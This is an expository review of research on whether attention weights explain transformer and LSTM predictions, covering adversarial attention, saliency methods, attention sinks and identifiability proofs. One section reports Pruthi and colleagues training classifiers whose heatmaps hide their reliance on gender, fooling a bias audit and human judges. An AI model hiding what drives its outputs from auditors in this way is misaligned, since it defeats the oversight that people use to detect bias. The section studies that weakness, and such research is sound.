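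The arithmetic of the output layer makes this result less surprising. In a network with two classes, the score depends on the attention weights αₜ only through Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ), where hₜ is the hidden state for word t and θ is the output layer's parameter vector. This is a weighted average of one number per word, and a score of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6. If "waste" and "was" both have values near −4.6, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the score. This can happen when the encoder has spread information about the negative verdict across the hidden states. Even when the values differ, an IMDB review of average length has 179 weights, which must satisfy only two equations. They must sum to 1 and produce the right average, which leaves 177 dimensions in which to look for alternative weights.

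Diabetes was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the notes are enough to identify a diabetic patient.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing but object to the second test for two reasons. First, the network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights arbitrarily means studying a different model. Jain and Wallace also ran a separate search for every text, and there may be no single network that could produce all the weights they found. Second, attention may provide *an* explanation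 without providing the only one, so finding another set of weights does not make the original explanation false.

They propose four tests of their own. The first replaces learned attention with equal weights on every hidden state. In another, they take the weights from the trained LSTM and give them to a much simpler model, which processes each word separately and cannot see its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

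| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, its own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anaemia (acute or chronic) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
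| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

On the two news datasets, the network does almost as well with equal attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these datasets can't help settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The very low correlations of 0.08 and 0.13 come from one of these datasets, 20 Newsgroups. The correlations are higher but still modest on IMDB and Diabetes, where learned attention weights do improve performance.

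The LSTM's attention weights helped the simple model on all four remaining datasets, and helped it more than weights the simple model learned itself. Arbitrary weights would not do this. But because the simple model was trained separately on the correct labels, its success shows only that the LSTM attends to words that are informative about the label. It does not show that the LSTM's own predictions depended on those words.

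In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention varies by chance by retraining the network from different random starting points, using eight models in all. The weights hardly changed on the Stanford sentences. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable. This gives Wiegreffe and Pinter's case only limited support, because if ordinary retraining produces different heatmaps for similar predictions, a heatmap depends partly on the random starting point.

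For the last test they built the kind of adversary that they thought Jain and Wallace should have used: a complete network, trained to match the original's predictions while attending differently. Training minimises

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the second counts. On IMDB, one adversary reached an F1 score of 0.906 with predictions that differed by 0.014 on average and weights that differed by a JSD of 0.405. Alternative weights therefore exist even when a single network has to produce them for every text. On Diabetes they came at a price: as the JSD rose from 0.409 to 0.646, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690.

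Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think the separate searches greatly exaggerate how easy it is. For a review praising the "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the separate search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. The adversaries' weights also worked poorly in the simple model. On IMDB it scored 0.700 with them, compared with 0.863 with equal weights, although on the anaemia notes they worked as well as the original weights. So the original weights usually carried information about the task that the alternatives lacked, even where the adversary itself predicted well with the alternatives.

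### Removing the most heavily weighted items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights correctly rank hidden states by their importance to the output, which they regard as the lowest standard that attention should meet. They did not address whether the hidden states still correspond to words, although an explanation can also fail if they don't. Their networks sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network changed its decision.

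In the main version of the network, the final attention step weighs whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision for 9.2% of Yahoo questions and 14.4% of IMDB reviews. This was still more often than when a random sentence was removed. In 8.7% of Yahoo cases, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision but removing a random one did not, and the reverse happened in 1.3%.

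The low totals are weak evidence against attention, because several sentences may each be enough to identify a question as being about sport. Removing any one of them would then leave the predicted topic unchanged, however the sentences were ranked. Serrano and Smith avoided this problem in a second experiment by removing items from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed, so that a better ranking needs fewer removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order but more than the gradient. In every network with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1.

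The encoder made a large difference, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments. In networks with no encoder, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. With a recurrent encoder over the full text, removing a very large share of the hidden states could leave the decision unchanged, probably because the encoder had copied the relevant information to many positions. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

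### Classifiers with misleading attention

Some researchers had used attention to audit classifiers for bias, such as by checking how much weight an occupation classifier gives to words like "she". In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested whether a developer could defeat such an audit. They trained classifiers to give very little attention to chosen words while still using them. One task was to use biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians, in data where gender was a strong clue. An ordinary LSTM classifier got 96.4% right and gave 50.3% of its attention to gender words. When those words were removed from the data, it got 93.3% right. The manipulated version, with the gender words present, gave them less than 0.01% of its attention and got 96.7% right.

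The difference between 93.3% and 96.7% leaves a little doubt about what the manipulated classifier used. Another task removes that doubt because its label records whether a biography's pronouns are male or female. BERT reached only 72.8% without the pronouns, but a manipulated version reached 99.9% with almost no attention on them.

Pruthi and colleagues also found out how the classifiers did this. The LSTM had moved the information about gender into the hidden states of neighbouring words before the attention step. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, the LSTM still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. A network without an encoder couldn't move information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that even a tiny weight was enough for them to affect the prediction.

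Manipulating attention sometimes reduced performance. In a task where film reviews had an irrelevant sentence attached, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0% when it had to avoid attending to the review, although BERT's accuracy stayed above 90%. In English-to-German translation, Pruthi and colleagues reduced the attention weight on the source words that match each translated word from 20.6% to 1.1%. The BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 20.6 but remained above the 18.5 of a model with equal weights.

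They then showed heatmaps from the occupation classifiers to three graduate students, with 50 examples of each kind. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and none of the manipulated classifier's. They rated the manipulated classifier's heatmaps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary classifier's, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries also hid the influence of gender from the students, but its heatmaps scored only 1.00 for trust because they tended to highlight a single uninformative word.

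Three students are a very small sample, but the finding about the classifiers doesn't depend on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter, like Pruthi and colleagues, object that Jain and Wallace found their weights through a separate search. The network never produces those weights, so nobody would rely on them as an explanation. This objection doesn't apply to the manipulated classifiers, which do produce their misleading weights. The study can't show how often attention weights are misleading when nobody has trained the model to make them so.

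### The case for input attribution instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, think that both sides overlooked a simpler point. People who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the person asking is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Methods designed for exactly this purpose already exist. Bastings and Filippova call them saliency methods; another name is input attribution. They describe three kinds:

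- Occlusion replaces a word's vector xᵢ with zeros and measures the change in the output, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0).
- Gradient methods multiply each word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to it, ∇ᵢf(x)·xᵢ, or use a refinement of this product.
- Propagation methods start from the output and distribute its value backwards, layer by layer, until they reach the input words.

The plain gradient can mislead when a model is very sure of its answer. At a score of 0.01, the curve that converts the network's internal total into a score has a slope of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at a score of 0.5. A small change to "waste" would therefore barely move the score, even if the word had done most of the work of bringing it down. Integrated gradients deal with this problem by averaging over a path from an uninformative baseline b, such as a vector of zeros, to the real input x:

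(xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), with k running from 1 to m

All three kinds of saliency method typically cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where an encoder may already have mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. They don't think the computation required is a good reason to avoid gradients, since it takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Even in translation, where attention seemed most suitable, they report that Ding and colleagues found better word alignments with saliency methods.

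For that goal and that user, this is a strong argument, but it depends on saliency methods working well. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that erasing a word creates a text unlike those in the training data, so the output may change because the input has become strange. They also acknowledge that a list of scores for single words can't show how words combine, as "not" and "good" do in "not good". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes similar criticisms. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so they may not predict the effect of removing a whole word. Removing words is a valid test only if the model was trained on texts with missing words.

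Bibal and colleagues defend continued work on attention. They argue that models learn attention anyway, so it would be convenient if it also explained predictions, and that the dispute has already led researchers to develop improved versions. Bastings and Filippova object to using attention weights as scores for input words, but not to studying what attention heads do.

### Four meanings of "explanation"

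The two sides define explanation differently, and each side's conclusion holds under its own definition. Jain and Wallace expect an explanation to identify the words responsible for a prediction, and they expect only one such set of words, or a few similar sets. Attention fails to meet this standard in most of the networks they tested. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly confirm this with adversarial models they trained, and they say the result should worry anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

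A less demanding standard is that the weights should rank input words by their effect on the output. The correlation results suggest that attention does this badly when an encoder mixes information between words, but this conclusion depends on the reliability of the measures used for comparison. Jain and Wallace say they don't mean to treat gradients or leave-one-out as the ground truth. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared several established attribution methods and found only slight agreement among them. If so, attention's disagreement with one of these methods doesn't prove that attention is wrong. Serrano and Smith's evidence is better on this point because they judged each ranking by what happened when they removed its top items.

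Attention weights describe a single step in the computation much better than they explain a prediction. The network did combine its hidden states in those proportions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter show that on some tasks the proportions reflect something useful it had learned. They call this partial transparency. It applies to the hidden states, and extending it to words requires further evidence that each state still mostly represents its own word.

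Some authors require only that an explanation be plausible to people. Jain and Wallace's experiments did not test this, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out, because they involved no human judges. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Vashishth and colleagues in which judges agreed closely on whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to a prediction. But plausibility is the wrong standard for an audit. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, manipulated heatmaps were plausible but concealed a classifier's reliance on gender.

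The answer depends on the task as well as the definition. Vashishth and colleagues also found that altering the weights does little harm to performance when a network classifies a single text, but significantly lowers it when the network has to relate two texts, as in translation or natural language inference. Most of the dispute rests on single-text classification, which may be the kind of task where attention affects predictions least.

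### Faithfulness tests on generative models

These experiments tested small models of their time, most with one recurrent layer and a choice of two to ten answers. Later authors often cite the 2019 papers as if they had settled the question for all models. For example, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) calls attention-based methods "simple but often unreliable" and cites Wiegreffe and Pinter in support, along with the two critical papers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) is more careful. It describes the earlier evidence as coming mostly from classifiers and tests generative models directly.

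Recent benchmarks have begun to compare attention with other methods on larger models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, topic and inference tasks. They average the attention weights over all heads and layers, keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

(s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)) / (s(full text) − s(empty input))

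where s is the model's score for its original answer. Suppose a model is 78% confident that a review is positive, 72% when it sees only the kept tokens and 50% when it sees nothing. Then 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the prediction survives. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the method beats, so a useless method should score about 50%.

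When Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, attention's win rates ranged from 44.0% to 94.9%, depending on the model and task. Attention beat the gradient in 25 of the 28 combinations. The gradient did worse than random selection in 14 combinations, and attention did so in four. In one review, the gradient picked out "a" and "movie", while attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". These results are the opposite of what Bastings and Filippova's work suggests. However, Bastings and Filippova didn't endorse any particular saliency method, and Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of their main comparison because it needs too much memory.

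The ranking also depends on the test. In a second version, Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other tokens with passages from different texts, which keeps the input closer to normal length and form. For Llama 3.2 on natural language inference, attention's win rate dropped from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's stayed at about 83%. On long film reviews, the same change raised attention's win rate for that model from 71.3% to 91.8%. For GPT-2 on short reviews, attention's win rate varied between 43.4% and 72.7% depending on the wording of the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty recommend trusting a result only when both versions of the test agree, as the two did for Qwen 2.5 on inference, with about 77% each. In the three models they checked for this, win rates did not correlate with how well the chosen tokens matched the tokens that people had marked as important.

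Some other benchmarks use a method's scores as the probabilities of keeping each word, then measure how much the output changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method whose scores average 0.6 then keeps three times as many words as one whose scores average 0.2, and may look more faithful for that reason alone. They rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. In their comparison on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, a method of their own that combines attention with gradients did well when the important words were removed, but no method was consistently best when only those words were kept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that measures such as these two are not equivalent, so a faithfulness score for attention would mean little without the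 name of the test.

The newer results therefore don't support a general conclusion that attention is worse than the alternatives, nor do they show that an attention heatmap can be trusted for a new model or task. They also lack the kind of evidence that made the case for induction and retrieval heads convincing. Attention averaged over every head in Llama 3.2 could be a poor guide to the model's predictions even if a few individual heads were very good guides, and Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that analyzing heads and layers separately might give a clearer picture.

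## Whether a large attention weight means a large effect

Even a heatmap of a single head shows only attention weights, but a token's contribution to the head's output also depends on the length of its value vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token of a text, whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a content word, whose value vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The first token looks four times as important in the heatmap but contributes less than a tenth as much.

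### Norm-based analysis

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring how much position j contributes to position i by the length, or norm, of the vector that an attention head moves from j to i. They call this norm-based analysis. The length is ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that i gives to j, and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head's value and output matrices produce from the activation at j.

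When they applied this to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia, the correction was modest for most tokens. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically lies between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average, but in the most variable head the length itself ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's separator tokens, which mark where a passage ends, receive a great deal of attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found that f(x) for a separator tends to be short where its weight is large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Separators therefore contribute little despite their large weights. This supports a guess by Clark and colleagues that attention to the separator is a "no-op", used when a head has nothing useful to copy.

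Very common words show a similar pattern. The rarer a word is, the longer its f(x) tends to be (a correlation of 0.75), while its attention weight is almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the influence of words such as "the" mainly through their value vectors, which an attention heatmap doesn't show.

In translation, attention can be checked against human judgments of which words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English, then matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, using contributions instead of weights reduced the alignment error rate from 29.8 to 25.0, where 0 is perfect. Two programs built for word alignment scored 28.4 and 21.0. The contribution-based alignments were also better than those from the gradient method of Ding and colleagues,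 whose work Bastings and Filippova had cited in favour of saliency methods.

The choice of which English word to match the weights to made an even larger difference. When the model has just received "a" and is about to write "student", heads in the early layers attend to "ein" ("a"), and only later layers attend to "Schüler" ("student"). Matching the weights to the word the model was about to write gave an error of 47.7 in the best layer, compared with 29.8 for the word it had just received. A reader can therefore know exactly how much a head took from "ein" and still match "ein" to the wrong English word.

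Length is also an incomplete measure of effect, because two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use a long contribution. A head's output is also only one part of an activation. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi and colleagues included in their analysis the existing activation, which each layer carries forward, and the normalization step that rescales it. They found that in models like BERT, the exchange of information between tokens changes activations less than researchers had assumed.

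### Attention sinks

In most current models, the token that attracts attention in this way is the first one, often a special marker that opens every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that in a typical prompt for Llama 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to this marker. They also found that 78% of the 16,128 heads in the 405-billion-parameter model give it an average weight above 0.8, compared with 46% of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter version. A heatmap averaged over all the heads of such a model would mostly show attention to a token with no meaning.

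Attention sinks are possible because a head's weights must sum to 1, so the head can't attend to nothing. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. When the head attends to the marker, as it does most of the time, it therefore adds very little to the activation, which Barbero and colleagues call an approximate no-op.

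The opening marker's activation also contains no information about the rest of the input, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary*. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. A given head therefore copies the same vector from the marker in every text.

An attention sink doesn't depend on which token comes first. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured an average weight of 0.563 on the first position in the layers they studied. When they set that token's embedding to zero, the weight hardly changed (0.561). When they instead gave it the second token's position information, the weight fell to 0.017. If a prompt for GPT-2 begins with the word "Honesty", a heatmap will probably show heavy attention to that word simply because it comes first. Many other models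 have sinks but lack the components responsible in GPT-2, so the cause must be different in those models.

If attention to the first token mostly does nothing, removing the heads that attend to it most should do little harm. Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). They ranked heads by their average weight on the first token, the opening marker, and removed those at the top. In Gemma-3-4B, removing 12.5% of the heads lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests from 0.648 to 0.641. Two existing pruning methods, which choose what to remove by the size of the model's parameters and activations, lowered it to 0.543 and 0.594.

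However, the same heads matter for other tasks. Removing these heads lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 0.392 to 0.263 and its score for summarising long reports from 0.270 to 0.140. Qwen3-4B's accuracy in mathematics fell further, from 0.861 to 0.317. One possible reason is that Sok and colleagues ranked the heads on multiple-choice questions, and a head that responds to a particular feature, such as an apostrophe, would look inactive in any text without it.

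### Why sinks still matter

The weight on a token can have a large effect even if the token contributes almost nothing, because that weight is unavailable to other tokens. Suppose the head in the opening example could no longer attend to the first token. The content word's weight would rise from 0.2 to 1, and its contribution from 1.0 to 5.0. The first token contributes only 0.08, but the weight on it reduces the head's output to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

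Barbero and colleagues think this restraint is the purpose of sinks. If every head in a deep model mixed tokens freely, the activations would become too similar to tell apart. To test this explanation, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the activations of other tokens when the opening marker was missing. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, since longer texts allow more mixing. Sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens and were much more common with longer ones. These results fit their explanation but don't rule out others.

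Removing a sink can severely harm a model. In small models always trained with the marker first, leaving it out eliminated the sink and raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first. Leaving out the marker hardly changed their prediction error, although it weakened the sink considerably in one of them.

Zhu and colleagues changed what the marker contains by letting it attend to every token at one layer while the model processes the prompt. The marker then collects information that later tokens can copy. Average accuracy on four tests with images rose from 77.3% to 78.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 72.7% to 73.9% in Gemma-3-12B. The gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but they appeared in all four image models tested. After the change, the marker received less attention and content tokens received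 more. Later tokens evidently copy from the marker, although it normally contains no information about the prompt.

### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace had found by search that very different attention weights could give a small classifier the same prediction. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for attention heads in transformers. They showed that for long enough texts the weights are not identifiable, meaning that they can't be worked out from the head's output, even given the value vectors.

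Consider a position that can draw on 100 tokens, in a head whose value vectors have 64 entries. Let δⱼ be a change to the weight on token j. The head's output stays the same if

Σⱼ δⱼvⱼ = 0

which amounts to 64 equations, one for each entry. The new weights must still sum to 1, so Σⱼ δⱼ = 0 as well. That makes 65 linear equations in 100 unknowns, which leave at least 100 − 65 = 35 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. In general there are at least n − d − 1, where n is the number of tokens and d the number of entries in a value vector. The new weights must also not be negative. But softmax makes every weight larger than zero, so a small enough change in any of these 35 directions is allowed. There are therefore infinitely many sets of weights that produce exactly the same output. Everything the model computes afterwards is the same too.

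A case with three tokens and one-entry value vectors can be checked by hand. Here n − d − 1 = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the weights can move freely in one direction, which adds 2c to the first weight and subtracts c from each of the others.

| | Token A (value 0) | Token B (value 1) | Token C (value −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's own weights | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative with little weight on A | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
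| Alternative with most weight on A | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Efficient attention | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Token A would look irrelevant or dominant depending on which of these weights a heatmap showed. But the range of possible weights is sometimes much narrower. If the head's own weights are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, no weight can change by more than 0.02 without another becoming negative. Brunner and colleagues also point out that, in general, there is little room for alternatives when nearly all the weight is on one token. The exception is when that token's value is close to a weighted average of the others. The result is a greater problem for heads that spread their attention widely than for a head that attends almost entirely to one token, as an induction head often does.

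### Replies to the proof

Brunner and colleagues propose a partial remedy called effective attention. It removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output by projecting the weights onto the directions that do affect it. In the example, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention of 0, 0.10 and −0.10. Token A correctly gets 0, because its value is zero. In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. The peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappears, which agrees with the norm-based analysis. However, effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so its values can't be read as shares.

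Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, regard this as a serious flaw in an explanation meant for people. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only changes that preserve both the output and the total of 1. It is the same for all three sets of weights in the example. Their proof that it is never negative is mistaken. With the values in the table and weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, efficient attention comes to about 0.33, 0.82 and −0.15. The 0.33 is for token A, which contributes nothing. Efficient attention gives exactly one set of numbers for each output, but these numbers can't always be read as shares, and a large one doesn't always mean a large contribution.

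A different reply is that the head could never have produced most of the alternative weights. Attention weights come from queries and keys, and the proof covers only what happens after the head has computed the weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that keys with 64 entries limit the patterns of scores a head can compute, because the table of scores for all pairs of tokens then has a rank of at most 64. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used Brunner and colleagues' method to construct 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each. Every set would have required a table with a rank above 64.

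This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights found by a separate search, and it makes the proof matter considerably less in practice. However, a thousand random attempts can't rule out an alternative that the model could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that the weights are more identifiable than the proof implies, and that smaller keys would make them more so. Smaller keys need not reduce accuracy in simple tasks. A one-layer classifier of film reviews reached 88.4% accuracy with single-entry keys and 80.3% with the usual 64 entries.

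Even without these replies, the proof would not show that attention weights have no effect. With 100 tokens, there are 99 independent ways to change the weights while keeping their total at 1. At least 35 of these leave the output unchanged, so up to 64 change it. The proof also does not make the head's actual weights uncertain, since anyone with access to the model can record them. But if a model could have attended quite differently and produced the same output, the weight on A in a heatmap is not enough by itself to support the claim that "the model gave this answer because it attended to A."

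### Tests that change attention in a working model

Researchers can change where a model attends and see what happens, instead of asking which weights could give the same output. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried to make models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They had some reason to expect this to help, because in OPT-1.3B, replacing the prepositions before a word usually made that word harder to predict than replacing the same number of content words did.

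Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the scores of these function tokens before the softmax, in every head of every layer. The largest constant raised attention to the tokens by 16% to 24%, although the researchers checked this only for tokens five places back. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer distances. The researchers put the net effect for that model at about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by as much as 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs.

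Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their activations, not through the attention they receive. That contrast is too sharp, because later tokens can get the information only by attending to something that contains it. On a more cautious reading, the result may mean that a model's heads already attend to function words about as much as is useful, or that shifting attention the same way in all heads does as much harm as good. Crosbie and Shutova had a far larger effect on behaviour when they blocked one specific pattern in about ten induction heads.

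Another of their arguments is weaker. They compared how quickly attention fades with distance in different models with how well those models recall a fact from earlier in a text. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. They take this as the opposite of what one would expect from fading attention. But attention fades less in OPT-1.3B than in LLaMA-1B, so one would expect OPT-1.3B to do better. Both models also did better at 80 tokens than at 10, where attention is much stronger. This is harder to reconcile with the attention view, but it is also hard to interpret, since changing the distance changed the spacing between the facts.

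In *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence*, Tran studied attention within technical terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text", using a binding score that measures how strongly heads link the words of a term into a unit. The score averaged 0.74 for real terms and 0.26 for nonsense ones, so it does reflect something about the terms. Early in training, models with higher scores handled the terms better (correlation 0.57), but later the correlation became slightly negative (−0.20).

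Removing the heads with strong binding lowered accuracy by 16.7 points in a model with 160 million parameters and raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. Tran suggests that the larger model had developed other ways of handling the terms and that the heads had become a hindrance. In OLMo and Qwen, which recognised the terms almost perfectly, removing the heads made hardly any difference. Among five versions of a small GPT-2 model trained from different random starting points, the heads helped in four and seemed to get in the way in the fifth. A strong attention pattern alone therefore doesn't show whether a head helps, hinders or makes no difference.

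### Attention to false claims

Nguyen and Salim (2026) ran the most relevant test for concepts such as belief in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*. They gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the models often answered no when X was false. For each false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, this share was higher on average when the answer was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

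Longer claims might receive more attention because they contain more tokens, and they might also be harder. Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted a regression that included the number of tokens in the claim. The difference remained significant in the same nine models. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.59 percentage points, almost the same as before.

It would be natural to conclude that attention to the claim causes the error: the model concentrates on whether X is true and loses sight of what the user asked. To test this, the researchers reduced the attention from the answer to the claim by subtracting a constant from the scores. Subtracting 2, for example, cuts a token's weight relative to the others to about 14% of its former value. They chose the best constant for each model on 50 questions and measured accuracy on the rest, including both true and false claims. The following table shows the results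 for six of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Attention to claim, right answers | Attention to claim, wrong answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 73.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8 | 7.1 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4 | 7.1 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 8.5 | 9.8 | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5 | 2.4 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 40.1 | 37.7 |

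Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly improved when its attention to the claim was reduced. The change also seems to have been fairly specific, because the model's accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell by only about 1 point. So in this model, attention to the claim does contribute to the errors. Gemma 3 27B had little room to improve, unlike the Qwen models. The largest Qwen model nearly doubled its attention to the claim when it answered wrongly, but reducing that attention did not improve its accuracy.

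A common cause would explain these results. Checking whether a claim is true may both increase attention to it and lead to a wrong answer, without the attention causing the error. Models that wrote out some reasoning before answering often checked the claim, and the answers in which they did so were much less accurate on false claims (25.1%, compared with 75.8% for the others). Telling the models that their job was not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", a much larger gain than reducing attention achieved in any model. Information about the claim could also have reached the answer indirectly, because the attention intervention blocked only direct attention from the answer to the claim. Other tokens in the prompt could still attend to the claim, and the answer could attend to those tokens.

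## Whether attending to a word means using that word's meaning

Indirect routes like the one Nguyen and Salim's intervention left open are normal in a transformer, because each layer adds information from other tokens to the activation at every position. A head in a middle layer that attends to the position of the word "banana" may therefore copy information that came from a different word, even though a heatmap labels the position "banana".

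### How much of a word remains at its position

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. For the activation eⱼ at each position, they calculated how strongly it responds to a small change in each input token xᵢ, as a share of its response to all tokens:

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

After the first layer, a position's own token contributed a median of 30.6% of the activation at that position. This share fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, about 30% of activations responded more to another token than to their own. Brunner and colleagues conclude that diagrams of one word attending to another show attention between mixtures of words.

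The percentages make the mixing look more complete than it is. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be only 1.7%, and many tiny effects can add up to a large total. The original token can also usually be recovered. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn activations back into input tokens, and even in the last layer, the closest token in the sentence was the right one 93% of the time. A heatmap label therefore usually identifies the word a position started from, but it doesn't show what information has been mixed in since or which part of the mixture a head uses.

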